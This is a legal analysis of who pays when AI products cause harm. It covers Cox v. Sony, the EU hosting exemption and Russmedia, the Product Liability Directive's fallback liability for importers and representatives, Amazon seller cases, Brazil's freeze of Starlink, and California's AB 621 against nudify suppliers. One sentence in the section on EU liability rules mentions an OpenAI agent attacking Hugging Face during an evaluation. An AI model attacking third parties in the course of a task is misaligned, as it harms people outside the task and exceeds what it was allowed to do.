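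The copyright scholar Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, objects that the phrase "tailored to infringement" appears nowhere in the Copyright Act or earlier copyright cases, including the concurring opinion that Thomas cited for it. The phrase does seem to be new, but its definition relies on the idea of substantial lawful uses, which the Court had used to protect the makers of video recorders in 1984. The word "only" is a larger change because it limits contributory liability to these two routes.

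Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with that limit. She would have allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, in which a court can infer intent when a defendant goes ahead despite being substantially certain of the consequences. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it has aided the shooting, whether or not he wanted it to happen. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a customer who announces that a more scrupulous company has just cut him off for years of piracy.

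Cox still won under Sotomayor's approach because it could not tell who had shared the song. A notice identified only a connection, which might serve a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or a whole university. After the bank's letter, the carrier in the Larkvoice case could not claim the same ignorance, because it had sold the numbers to a single business, and every call that business made seems to have been part of the fraud. Sotomayor's reasoning might therefore make the carrier liable, while the majority's would not, since phone numbers have plenty of lawful uses and the carrier did not promote them for fraud.

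The decision also weakened a safe harbour. A 1998 statute protects internet providers from secondary liability for certain kinds of infringement if they terminate repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sony argued that this protection would be pointless if providers faced no liability anyway. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences and does not impose liability. He was probably right about the text, but Sotomayor's argument about incentives was stronger. Companies have little reason to meet the conditions for a protection they no longer need, and Cox's own lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing from now on.

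### How far Cox reaches

The effect of the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision on copyright claims against AI companies is fairly clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects it to be harder to hold these companies liable for their users' infringement. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises that product design, marketing and internal messages will now be the main evidence. A developer that offers a general speech model is in a strong position unless it advertises the model as a way to copy famous singers.

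Lawyers disagree about how narrow the ruling is. Batliner and Wilson (2026), in *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox. v. Sony Means*, call the holding narrow and think that knowingly serving repeat infringers could still support a finding of intent on other facts. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that there are only two ways to prove intent. Their stronger point is that the ruling does not affect vicarious liability, or direct liability for companies that copy or host the material themselves.

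Outside copyright, *Cox* is persuasive authority at most. Thomas relied on the Copyright Act's silence about secondary liability and on the Court's reluctance to go beyond its own copyright precedents, and neither reason applies to Ruth's fraud claim. In *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, Lyons (2026) welcomes the ruling but accepts that it creates no general requirement of intent for claims against intermediaries. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* predicts that defendants in trademark cases will still try to use it. They probably will, and with *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* they can cite three Supreme Court decisions in four years that refused to hold a supplier liable for knowing in general terms that some customers were breaking the law.

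A legislature can still choose a different test. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could add a knowledge or notice rule to the Copyright Act.

### Europe's hosting exemption and Russmedia

Notice is central to European law on intermediary liability, but no longer to American copyright law. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about, or that it removes quickly after finding out. For damages claims, it can also lose the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A sufficiently precise notice can give the company this knowledge. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users or search for illegal activity. Companies that only transmit data have an exemption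 that does not depend on what they know, although courts can still order them to stop an infringement.

Article 6, like the American copyright safe harbour, creates no liability itself. If the app store ignored a clear notice about Larkvoice, it would lose its exemption, but a victim would still need a claim against it under national law.

In December 2025 the EU's highest court held that the exemption does not excuse a platform from its duties under data protection law. The case began in August 2018, when an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely claimed that a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court reversed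 the award because it found that Russmedia was only a host, and a third court asked the EU court for guidance.

According to *Data protection* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has given explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. The national court still has to decide whether the woman receives her money.

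Russmedia responded to notice about as well as anyone could expect, removing the advertisement within an hour, but this did not satisfy the Court. The duties arise before any complaint and apply even to a company that had no idea the advertisement was false, because the Court treated Russmedia as jointly responsible for the data and so answerable for its own conduct. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) lists the facts that led to this finding: Russmedia's terms of use let it exploit what users posted, it controlled how advertisements appeared, and it was willing to accept anonymous ones.

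It is not clear how widely the ruling applies. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) think its reasoning could affect any platform that makes money from user content containing personal data. Woods is more cautious, noting that the case depended on the data being sensitive, that the duty to prevent copying is not strict liability, and that the Court relied on an older directive's wording, which the Digital Services Act does not repeat. The Court said these checks do not amount to general monitoring, but did not explain how a marketplace could find the sensitive advertisements without scanning all of them.

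The same uncertainty would affect a European victim of Larkvoice. A recording of a grandson's voice is personal data, but an ordinary recording is not necessarily sensitive data, so the ruling may not require an app store or a social network to check who uploaded it. The ruling would much more clearly cover a fake sexual image of the grandson. heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* warns that the ruling amounts to the end of anonymous posting on forums and classified sites, since operators must identify users whenever sensitive data may be involved.

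### When the wrongdoer's absence becomes part of the test

In *Cox*, Thomas acknowledged that suing individual file-sharers does little to reduce piracy, but he gave that fact no weight in deciding whether Cox was liable. European courts have sometimes taken it into account when deciding liability.

*Delfi v. Estonia* (2015) concerned a large Estonian news site that invited anonymous comments. An article about a ferry company attracted 185 of them, including hate speech and threats against one man. Delfi removed the offending comments about six weeks later, when the man's lawyers complained, and Estonian courts ordered it to pay him €320. The European Court of Human Rights held, by 15 votes to two, that this did not violate Delfi's freedom of expression.

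The judges weighed four things: the context of the comments, what Delfi had done to prevent or remove them, the consequences for the company, and whether the victim could realistically have sued the commenters instead. On the last point, they found that attempts to trace commenters in Estonia had produced mixed results and that Delfi had set up nothing to help victims identify them, both of which supported holding Delfi liable. The judges also cited an earlier case in which they had accepted shifting the risk to a media company because such companies usually have more money than the person who defamed the victim. So they considered anonymity and inability to pay, but only alongside Delfi's commercial interest in the comments and its slow response to obviously unlawful ones. Delfi could have avoided liability by removing those comments promptly.

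Germany's top civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, lets copyright holders make internet access providers block a website only when the wrongdoer is out of reach. In two cases it decided in November 2015, music companies wanted access providers to block websites that linked to pirated songs. The court held in *Urheberrechtsverletzung im Internet* (2015) that a rights holder must first make reasonable efforts against the site's operator, who commits the infringement, and the host, whose services contribute to it. The rights holder can pursue the access provider only if those efforts fail or have no prospect of success, so that the rights holder would otherwise have no remedy.

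The claimants lost both cases because they had not done enough to pursue the site operators or hosts first. *First things first* (Mimler, 2016) explains that one claimant had obtained an injunction against a site operator but could not deliver it because the address was fictitious. The other had tried and failed to get an order against a host in Russia. The judges thought both should have done more, for instance by hiring private investigators or involving the authorities. In a 2022 case, the court again rejected a blocking claim, this time from scientific publishers who said they could not identify the sites' operators. Mondaq's *Blocking access to websites* reports that the court expected the publishers to seek an interim order against the operator or host first.

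This order of pursuit suits a record company with a catalogue to protect for decades, but it would serve Ruth badly. The Larkvoice group needs only eight weeks, so the calls would have stopped before an investigator could confirm that the cloud account did not lead to the group. A workable rule for fraud would have to excuse the search when delay would defeat its purpose, or let the victim go straight to whoever can disconnect the numbers.

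A more basic difficulty is that a wrongdoer's absence has no bearing on whether the intermediary did anything wrong. Two carriers might sell numbers on identical terms, one to a swindler in Columbus with a house and savings, the other to the Larkvoice group. If only the second carrier has to pay, it pays because of where its customer lives. Lyons similarly argues that liability should generally stay with the person directly responsible, particularly when a technology has many lawful uses.

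The German rule largely escapes this objection because, as Mimler notes, this kind of liability leads to an order to end the infringement and prevent more of it, but not to damages. An order to block a site implies no wrongdoing by the access provider. Even so, the provider has a duty only after receiving notice of a clear violation, so the wrongdoer's absence is never sufficient alone. Requiring that absence mostly protects the intermediary, who can send the claimant to look for someone closer to the wrong.

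The objection is also much weaker when the intermediary helped to put the wrongdoer out of reach. Russmedia accepted advertisements from people it could not name, and Delfi gave victims no way to find its commenters. A more extreme example is the Bundesgerichtshof's *Content Delivery Network* (2025). The defendant speeds up and protects websites by routing their traffic through its own servers, so anyone who looks up a site's address sees the defendant's instead. A record company asked it several times for the real address of a pirate music site. The defendant did not provide it, and pointed to a programme through which, it said, approved rights holders could obtain such information. An appeals court in Cologne held the defendant itself liable for the infringement. In July 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, partly to find out whether the rules for video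 and file-hosting platforms also apply to such a network.

American law can treat the same ignorance as a defence. In Sotomayor's analysis, Cox escaped liability because it did not know who was infringing, and the gun makers benefited from not knowing which dealers supplied the cartels. Neither Cox nor the gun makers had hidden the wrongdoers, and it would be unfair to blame Cox for failing to identify everyone who uses a family's Wi-Fi. A carrier that sells ten thousand phone numbers without checking the buyer's name is different, because it could easily have checked.

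If the carrier did check and the group still got through, none of the three tests would make it pay for losses that occurred before the engineer's message or the bank's letter. Only strict liability would, and a legislature would have to be willing to adopt it openly.

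## Importers, local representatives and affiliates of foreign developers

European lawmakers have openly adopted strict liability for defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove only damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The directive also lists the companies that must pay when the maker is outside the EU. This is fallback liability, which makes a named second party liable when the first is unidentified or outside the jurisdiction.

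The directive applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date a day later, so products launched on 9 December would have come under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

### From the maker down to the platform

Suppose that in 2027 Ana, who lives in Zagreb, buys a heater whose AI software learns when to warm each room. The maker is in Shenzhen and has no office in the EU. After a faulty software update, the heater overheats and starts a fire. Ana has €6,000 in medical costs and €40,000 of damage to her flat, and she pays €1,000 to recover family photographs from a burnt computer.

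The manufacturer owes her the full €47,000 wherever it is based. If the fault lay in a component, such as a model the manufacturer bought from a software firm, that firm owes her the same sum, though she can collect it only once. Since the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the importer liable, along with any authorised representative, meaning someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out specified tasks. Ana can sue either of them immediately. She doesn't have to show that she first tried to sue in China, whereas the German rule on blocking websites might require that.

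If there is no importer or representative in the EU, liability passes to a fulfilment provider. A fulfilment provider is a company that performs at least two of four services (storing, packing, addressing and dispatching) for goods it does not own. Postal and parcel companies are exempt.

A distributor, such as the shop that sold the heater, is liable only if Ana cannot identify any of these parties in the EU. She must ask the shop to name one of them or its own supplier, and the shop has one month to answer. If it names its supplier, she has to ask the supplier the same question, so a chain of three resellers could take three months. Her three-year period to sue does not start until she knows, or should know, who is liable.

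Online platforms are last in line for liability. A marketplace that only hosts a seller's listing normally keeps its exemption under the Digital Services Act. It loses the exemption if the listing would lead an average consumer to think that the platform or a trader under its control was supplying the heater. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming someone else within a month. A platform that also stores and ships the goods counts as a fulfilment provider.

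| How the heater reached Ana | Who in the EU owes her €47,000 |
|---|---|
| A Dutch wholesaler imported it | The wholesaler |
| The maker sold it directly but had appointed a representative in Dublin | The representative |
| The maker sold it directly, and a Polish warehouse stored and dispatched it | The warehouse |
| A Zagreb shop sold it and cannot say where it came from | The shop, after a month |
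| An untraceable seller posted it from China through a listing that looked like the marketplace's own | The marketplace, after a month |
| The same seller used a listing that clearly named an independent trader | Nobody |

Liability under Article 8 depends on where a company is based, not on whether it can pay. If the Dutch wholesaler is a shell company with €5,000 in the bank, the shop can avoid liability by naming it, and Ana will collect only €5,000. The directive allows but does not require governments to set up compensation schemes for such cases, and it does not require importers to buy insurance. Shavell's judgment-proof problem can therefore recur one step down the supply chain.

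A solvent wholesaler has the opposite complaint, that it could owe €47,000 for an update that the maker sent two years after the heater arrived and that nobody at the wholesaler ever saw. Proving that the heater was safe on arrival is no defence when the defect comes from software the maker still controls. But the wholesaler can choose its suppliers. If one heater in 10,000 causes a fire like Ana's, the liability adds about €4.70 to the cost of each heater. If one in 500 does, it adds €94, and a sensible importer will stop selling that brand, provided it can tell which brands cause more fires.

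An importer that pays can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the directive, explains that the manufacturer should ultimately bear the cost because it is best able to avoid defects. If a manufacturer in Shenzhen ignores the claim, the cost stays with the importer. A prudent importer will therefore ask for a deposit or proof of insurance before ordering.

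The same rules can make an importer liable for harm that a criminal helped cause. If a hacker had used a security flaw to overheat the heater, the importer would still owe Ana full compensation, with no deduction for the hacker's share. The German bill gives this kind of attack as its example. But the importer is liable only if the product is defective, and a speech model that copies voices well is doing what its developer built it to do. A victim might argue that the public is entitled to expect safeguards against copying without consent. The European Union's recitals do require courts to consider foreseeable misuse, but their examples are a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children, which are very different from criminals retraining a model and removing its watermark.

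### Lost money and missing evidence

If Ruth lived in Zagreb, she could not recover her $9,000 under the directive, even if she proved a defect. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. It does not cover financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy or discrimination. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so a victim who developed an anxiety disorder after a fake kidnapping call could claim for therapy and lost wages if she could prove a defect.

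This exclusion matters for AI agents because they often handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses from its AI agent, and that the directive will not change this. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it empties a bank account. Contract law or a negligence claim may still help the customer.

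Ana would also have trouble proving a defect in software that she cannot inspect. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. An importer may have only invoices to disclose. The court must still presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult and Ana shows that one is likely. Under the recitals, she need not explain how the AI system works to establish that difficulty. The importer can try to rebut the presumption, but will find this hard without access to the software. Importers therefore have a reason to insist on technical records from the maker.

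### Countries that have missed the deadline

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many governments are late. Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

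The delay affects victims because, under EU law, a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Ana is better off living in Croatia. If she lived in Vienna and Austria still had no new law, she would have to rely on the old law, which a court would interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allowed. She might also sue the Austrian state for its delay.

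EU governments may not make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient, apart from a few permitted exceptions, but the rules may still differ between countries in practice. Reed Smith reports that Denmark wants to keep its own rule for distributors, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. Denmark regards this as a separate, fault-based claim that the directive does not affect. If the EU's courts disagree, Danish distributors will face only the one-month rule.

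### Who imports a download?

The directive defines an importer as anyone who places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, meaning the first to supply it there commercially. For heaters, the importer is usually whoever buys a container-load and resells it. But an AI developer in Shenzhen or San Francisco can sell subscriptions from its own website, which makes the developer itself the first supplier. Its customers are not importers if they only use the service privately. There is no fulfilment provider either, because nobody packs or stores anything. Unless the developer has a representative, a reseller or a platform that meets the conditions above, nobody in the EU is on the list.

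This gap is serious because lawmakers deliberately covered software used through the cloud, yet victims of a foreign developer that sells this way may have no local defendant. A Frankfurt data centre that only rents out processors would not fill the gap, because it does not supply the software. A Frankfurt company that offers a foreign model as a paid service plausibly would, either as the importer or, if it puts its own name on the service, as the manufacturer.

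The German government notes that the injured person has to prove who the importer was, which is easier when there is a customs declaration than when the product was downloaded. Its bill does address another problem: a foreign maker could try to avoid liability by arguing that it sold its product only outside the EU and that somebody else brought it in. The drafters therefore replaced "placed on the market", which refers to the EU market, with a broader term for putting a product into circulation.

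Open-weight models raise a further problem because the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. Software does not qualify just because it is free of charge. Companies often give products away for business reasons, and the directive normally covers software supplied in exchange for personal data. Uploading a model to a public repository is not in itself a commercial supply. A university that publishes a speech model is probably exempt, but the recitals do not settle whether a company is exempt if it publishes one to attract customers to its paid cloud service.

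The recitals also describe open-source licences as letting anyone run, change and redistribute the software. Many developers of open-weight models forbid certain uses, as Microsoft did when it prohibited impersonation with VibeVoice. A court that read the description strictly could deny these developers the exemption because they had tried to prevent misuse. Courts could avoid this poor result by treating a ban on illegal uses as compatible with an open licence.

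### Rebranding and retraining a foreign model

Suppose a Munich company downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, retrains it to advise people who care for elderly relatives, and sells it as Klara. A daughter follows Klara's advice to give her father twice the safe dose of a medicine, and he spends a week in hospital. The Munich company is the manufacturer because it developed Klara and put its own name on it. If the Chinese developer qualifies for the open-source exemption, only the Munich company of the two can be liable under the directive. It is liable for defects in the original model as well as in its own work.

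A company that keeps the original name can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the maker's consent and then supplies it. Where product safety rules set no other test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part it did not affect. For example, a company that put a new motor in a washing machine could use this defence if the old door caused the damage. A company that retrained an AI model would have difficulty showing that any behaviour was unaffected, because retraining can adjust millions of the model's parameters at once.

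The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI safety, puts most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one, such as screening job applicants.

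General-purpose models, which developers train for many different tasks, come under separate rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the Chinese model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the Munich company would have to use more than 10²⁴. Retraining for a single task typically takes a tiny fraction of that. The company would therefore be liable as a manufacturer for Klara's mistakes but would not have to document how the underlying model was trained, which it could hardly do.

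The guidelines also cover developers that try to stay out of Europe. Tencent, for example, has released models under licences that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a system for sale there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. This makes importing such a model unattractive, since the importer must document training it did not carry out.

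### Representatives who may have to pay

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to some systems whose output people use in the EU. To give regulators someone to deal with, Articles 22 and 54 require foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The representative keeps technical documents for ten years, answers the authorities' questions, and must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

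An authorised representative appointed under the AI Act may face heavy liability under the Product Liability Directive, even though its duties seem clerical. The Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers, so its own definition of an authorised representative is broad enough to include one appointed under the Act. A small Dublin firm that agrees to store documents for a foreign developer could therefore be strictly liable for every injury that the developer's product causes in the EU. The firm would have good reason to charge for that risk, or to take the job through a company with no assets. If a developer ignores the AI Act and appoints nobody, victims have no representative to sue. The combined rules thus penalise the more law-abiding foreign developers unless regulators pursue the rest.

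### The dispute over new AI liability rules

In 2022 the Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 that split the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability law that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

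Accidents during testing had revived the subject of liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, explains that several members of parliament saw a gap in the law when AI companies' experiments harmed others. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation falls into this gap because the Product Liability Directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service.

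Kokalari's argument is weaker on compensation than on prevention. The AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but it gives victims no right to damages. A new law could create that right, and might also cover financial losses like Ruth's. But van Sparrentak's phone charger comparison works best for developers that a court can already reach. A right to sue OpenAI over a test would not help against an unidentified group abroad. Unlike Article 8, the 2022 proposal also did not list importers and distributors.

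### American sellers and the Amazon cases

American law, by contrast, started with seller liability and later narrowed it. Under the usual common-law rule, anyone in the business of selling a defective product is strictly liable for it, including small retailers. Many state legislatures later protected sellers that had no part in the defect, but restored their liability when the victim could not recover from the manufacturer. In Texas, a seller loses the protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Ohio has similar exceptions, plus one for a supplier that fails to answer a victim's written request for the manufacturer's name. Unlike Article 8, these statutes make the seller's liability depend partly on whether the manufacturer can pay.

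None of this would help Ruth, because Ohio's product liability statute covers tangible goods and excludes purely financial loss. A fallback rule also doesn't help anyone if the reachable company isn't a "seller", and courts have disagreed over whether Amazon is one.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery from a Hong Kong company exploded and burned a California woman. *Platform Liability Is Expanding* (Etemad and Kilger, 2026) recounts that an appeals court allowed her strict liability claim against Amazon because Amazon was substantially involved in the sale. The Hong Kong company had not appeared in court, and the judges noted that Amazon might be the only party in the distribution chain that an injured customer could reach. A year later, *Loomis v. Amazon* extended the reasoning to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly, since Amazon had taken the order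 and the payment.

The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that a third party sold through Amazon. The court held that only someone who has held and given up legal title to a product counts as its seller. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote control but never owned it. The Texas exception for cases where the maker is beyond the court's reach applies only to sellers, so it did not apply to Amazon.

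The next table compares these rulings with the likely result under Article 8 if there was no importer or representative in the EU.

| Case | Amazon's part in the sale | State court's ruling | Likely result under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolger* | Stored and shipped the battery | Amazon can be strictly liable | Liable as a fulfilment provider |
| *Loomis* | Took the order and payment; the seller shipped the hoverboard | Amazon can be strictly liable | Liable only if the listing was misleading and Amazon named nobody within a month |
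| *McMillan* | Stored and shipped the remote control | Amazon is not a seller | Liable as a fulfilment provider |

Europe is stricter than Texas, but it is more lenient than California towards a platform that never touches the goods. California's approach suits AI best, because a court learns little about an app from who owns or warehouses it. An app store that reviews Larkvoice, takes the payment and keeps a commission resembles Amazon in *Loomis*. Other states may or may not follow California. Etemad and Kilger report that in 2026 a federal appeals court asked Minnesota's highest court whether a company that facilitates and fulfils a third party's sale can be strictly liable.

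The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. It would also require foreign developers to name an American agent for service, someone who accepts legal papers on their behalf, before they offer an AI system in the United States. Serving a company in China through official channels can take many months, so an agent would help plaintiffs. But the Larkvoice group would never appoint one. Even when a developer did, the agent would not owe victims anything, and a developer with no American assets could still ignore a judgment.

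### Brazil, X and Starlink

A company can also remove a representative it already has. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered the social network X to block accounts that he believed were spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and fines accumulated. On 17 August X announced it was closing its Brazilian office and accused Moraes of threatening to arrest its legal representative. Moraes could then no longer reach staff who could carry out his orders, or enough of X's money to cover the fines.

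Moraes then froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and X, and Moraes treated the companies as one economic group. At the end of August he also ordered internet providers to block X in Brazil. In September he ordered the transfer of about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) to the treasury, roughly 11 million of it from Starlink. He also lifted the freeze. X appointed a new representative a week later, paid further fines, and returned in October.

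The freeze produced the money, and its supporters argued that X had deliberately put itself out of reach while still serving millions of Brazilians. Brazilian courts sometimes hold one company in a group responsible for another's debts, particularly debts to workers and consumers. Without some such power, an owner could keep all the assets in one company and all the liabilities in another.

Starlink objected that it had nothing to do with X's fines and that Moraes had acted in secret, without giving it a chance to respond. The two companies had different shareholders, so Starlink's investors were paying for a dispute over posts on X. Starlink was a very poor choice of target by Kraakman's test of reliable prevention, because its managers could not remove posts from X. The only link between the companies was Musk. He could stop the misconduct, and he stood to lose from the freeze, as did SpaceX's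 other owners.

The freeze seems easier to defend as a way to collect a debt than as a way to change X's conduct. X appointed a representative only after the nationwide block had cut it off from its Brazilian audience for three weeks. A statute could meet much of Starlink's objection by defining in advance when one company is liable for another under the same control, and by guaranteeing the second company a hearing before a judge freezes its accounts. But an owner who knew the rule could keep the second company's money outside the country as well.

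## Cutting off nudify services and foreign AI apps

The Brazilian judge had leverage over X because the company wanted its Brazilian users back. The operators of nudify services also want customers in countries whose courts they ignore, but they rarely have anything like Starlink's bank accounts for a judge to freeze, and many hide who they are. Officials in California first sued the operators, and have since turned to the companies that sell, host and advertise their products.

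### Suing the operators

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024), his office had counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in six months. At first the office did not know who owned some of the sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that an amended complaint in March 2025 named several of these owners, including two Estonian companies. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. Some domain registrars, the companies that register web addresses, helped take sites down. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California.

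Progress then slowed. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that eleven of the original sites had shut, "at least in California". His office had served eight defendants, and two of them had settled. He expected default judgments against three more, including the Estonian companies. Courts grant such judgments when a defendant does not respond, but someone would still have to enforce them abroad.

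A site closed only to Californians still operates elsewhere, and customers of the 11 closed sites had many others to use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, identified 181 nudify websites that together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Chiu's office had counted visits rather than unique visitors, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether traffic rose or fell.

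The same study contains the best argument for pursuing suppliers. A fairly small number of linked operators run many of the sites, and they share hosting and branding. A host might take down a dozen sites at once by closing one operator's account, which a prosecutor would need years of litigation to achieve.

### California's AB 621

California law already let people sue anyone who made and published fake sexual images of them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 2026, also lets them sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" that conduct.

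Suppose Maya, a nurse in Fresno, finds a fake nude picture of herself on a public web page. A colleague made it for $10 on a nudify site. She can sue both the colleague and the site's owner, because the statute treats whoever runs such a site as having created and published the picture. It also presumes that the owner knew she had not consented unless he produces her written consent. A notice telling users to get permission is no defence. But nobody can identify the owner, so her lawyer will look at the site's suppliers.

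The statute makes it easier to prove a case against anyone whose service "enables the ongoing operation" of a deepfake pornography service. It does not define that phrase or list the companies it covers. The table gives a likely reading.

| Supplier | Does it enable the site's "ongoing operation"? |
|---|---|
| Web host or cloud company | Yes, because the site cannot run without one |
| Card processor, or an app store that collects the money | Very probably |
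| Domain registrar | Probably, since visitors need the address |
| Developer that runs the image model for the site on its own servers | Probably |
| Social network that sells it advertising | Arguable, since the site could run without advertisements |
| Developer of open weights that the site downloaded | Probably not, because it provides nothing after the download |
| Internet access provider | Exempt if it merely carries the traffic |

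The narrower definition of a deepfake pornography service may matter more. It covers only services whose "primary purpose" is to create digitally made or altered sexual images. A site that advertises undressing obviously qualifies. A face-swapping app that people mostly use for jokes probably does not, even if it can put a stranger's face on a naked body. Its suppliers could still be liable for knowingly facilitating the abuse, but the plaintiff would have to prove their knowledge without the statutory help available in clearer cases.

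That help begins with a notice to the supplier, which only a depicted person or a public prosecutor can send. The notice must name the service, describe in general terms what the supplier provides, include the sender's contact details, and contain enough evidence to show that the supplier is serving an illegal deepfake pornography service. If the supplier prominently displays a customer service address or a special reporting channel, the notice must go there. A journalist or research group cannot send a valid notice, but a published investigation may help prove what a supplier knew.

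The supplier then has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop serving the site. A court can extend the period only to protect a law enforcement investigation. If the supplier misses the deadline, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the violations. The statute does not call this presumption conclusive, so a supplier can probably rebut it, for example by proving that the site was never its customer. Acting in time avoids the presumption but is not a safe harbour. A plaintiff who obtained emails showing that the supplier had known about the violations for a year could still sue.

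The notice may help the next victim more than it helps Maya. Her colleague made the picture in February. If she writes to the card processor on 1 March, it has until 31 March to act. The processor could argue that it did nothing wrong until it ignored her notice, and so did not cause her harm. A public prosecutor avoids this difficulty because the statute does not require prosecutors to prove actual harm to anyone. Prosecutors are also better placed to work out which site made an image. Chiu's chief deputy told the Los Angeles Times that the images have no marks linking them to the site that made them.

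A victim who wins can recover what the defendant earned from the picture, plus either her own losses or a sum between $1,500 and $50,000. The upper limit rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Malice means intending to harm her, or acting despicably while knowing the likely consequences and deliberately doing nothing to avoid them. The two upper limits were previously $30,000 and $150,000. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. A prosecutor can obtain a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

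The statute does not say what counts as one violation, and an app store's incentives depend heavily on the definition. Suppose a store ignores a notice about an app that brings in $1 million, of which the store keeps 30%, or $300,000. If selling the app is a single violation, the penalty is $25,000, which would hardly persuade a store to look for such apps unless a court also made it give up the commission. If each of 10,000 images is a violation, the penalty is $250 million, which might persuade the store to drop every app that edits photographs of people.

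### Counting apps in the Apple and Google stores

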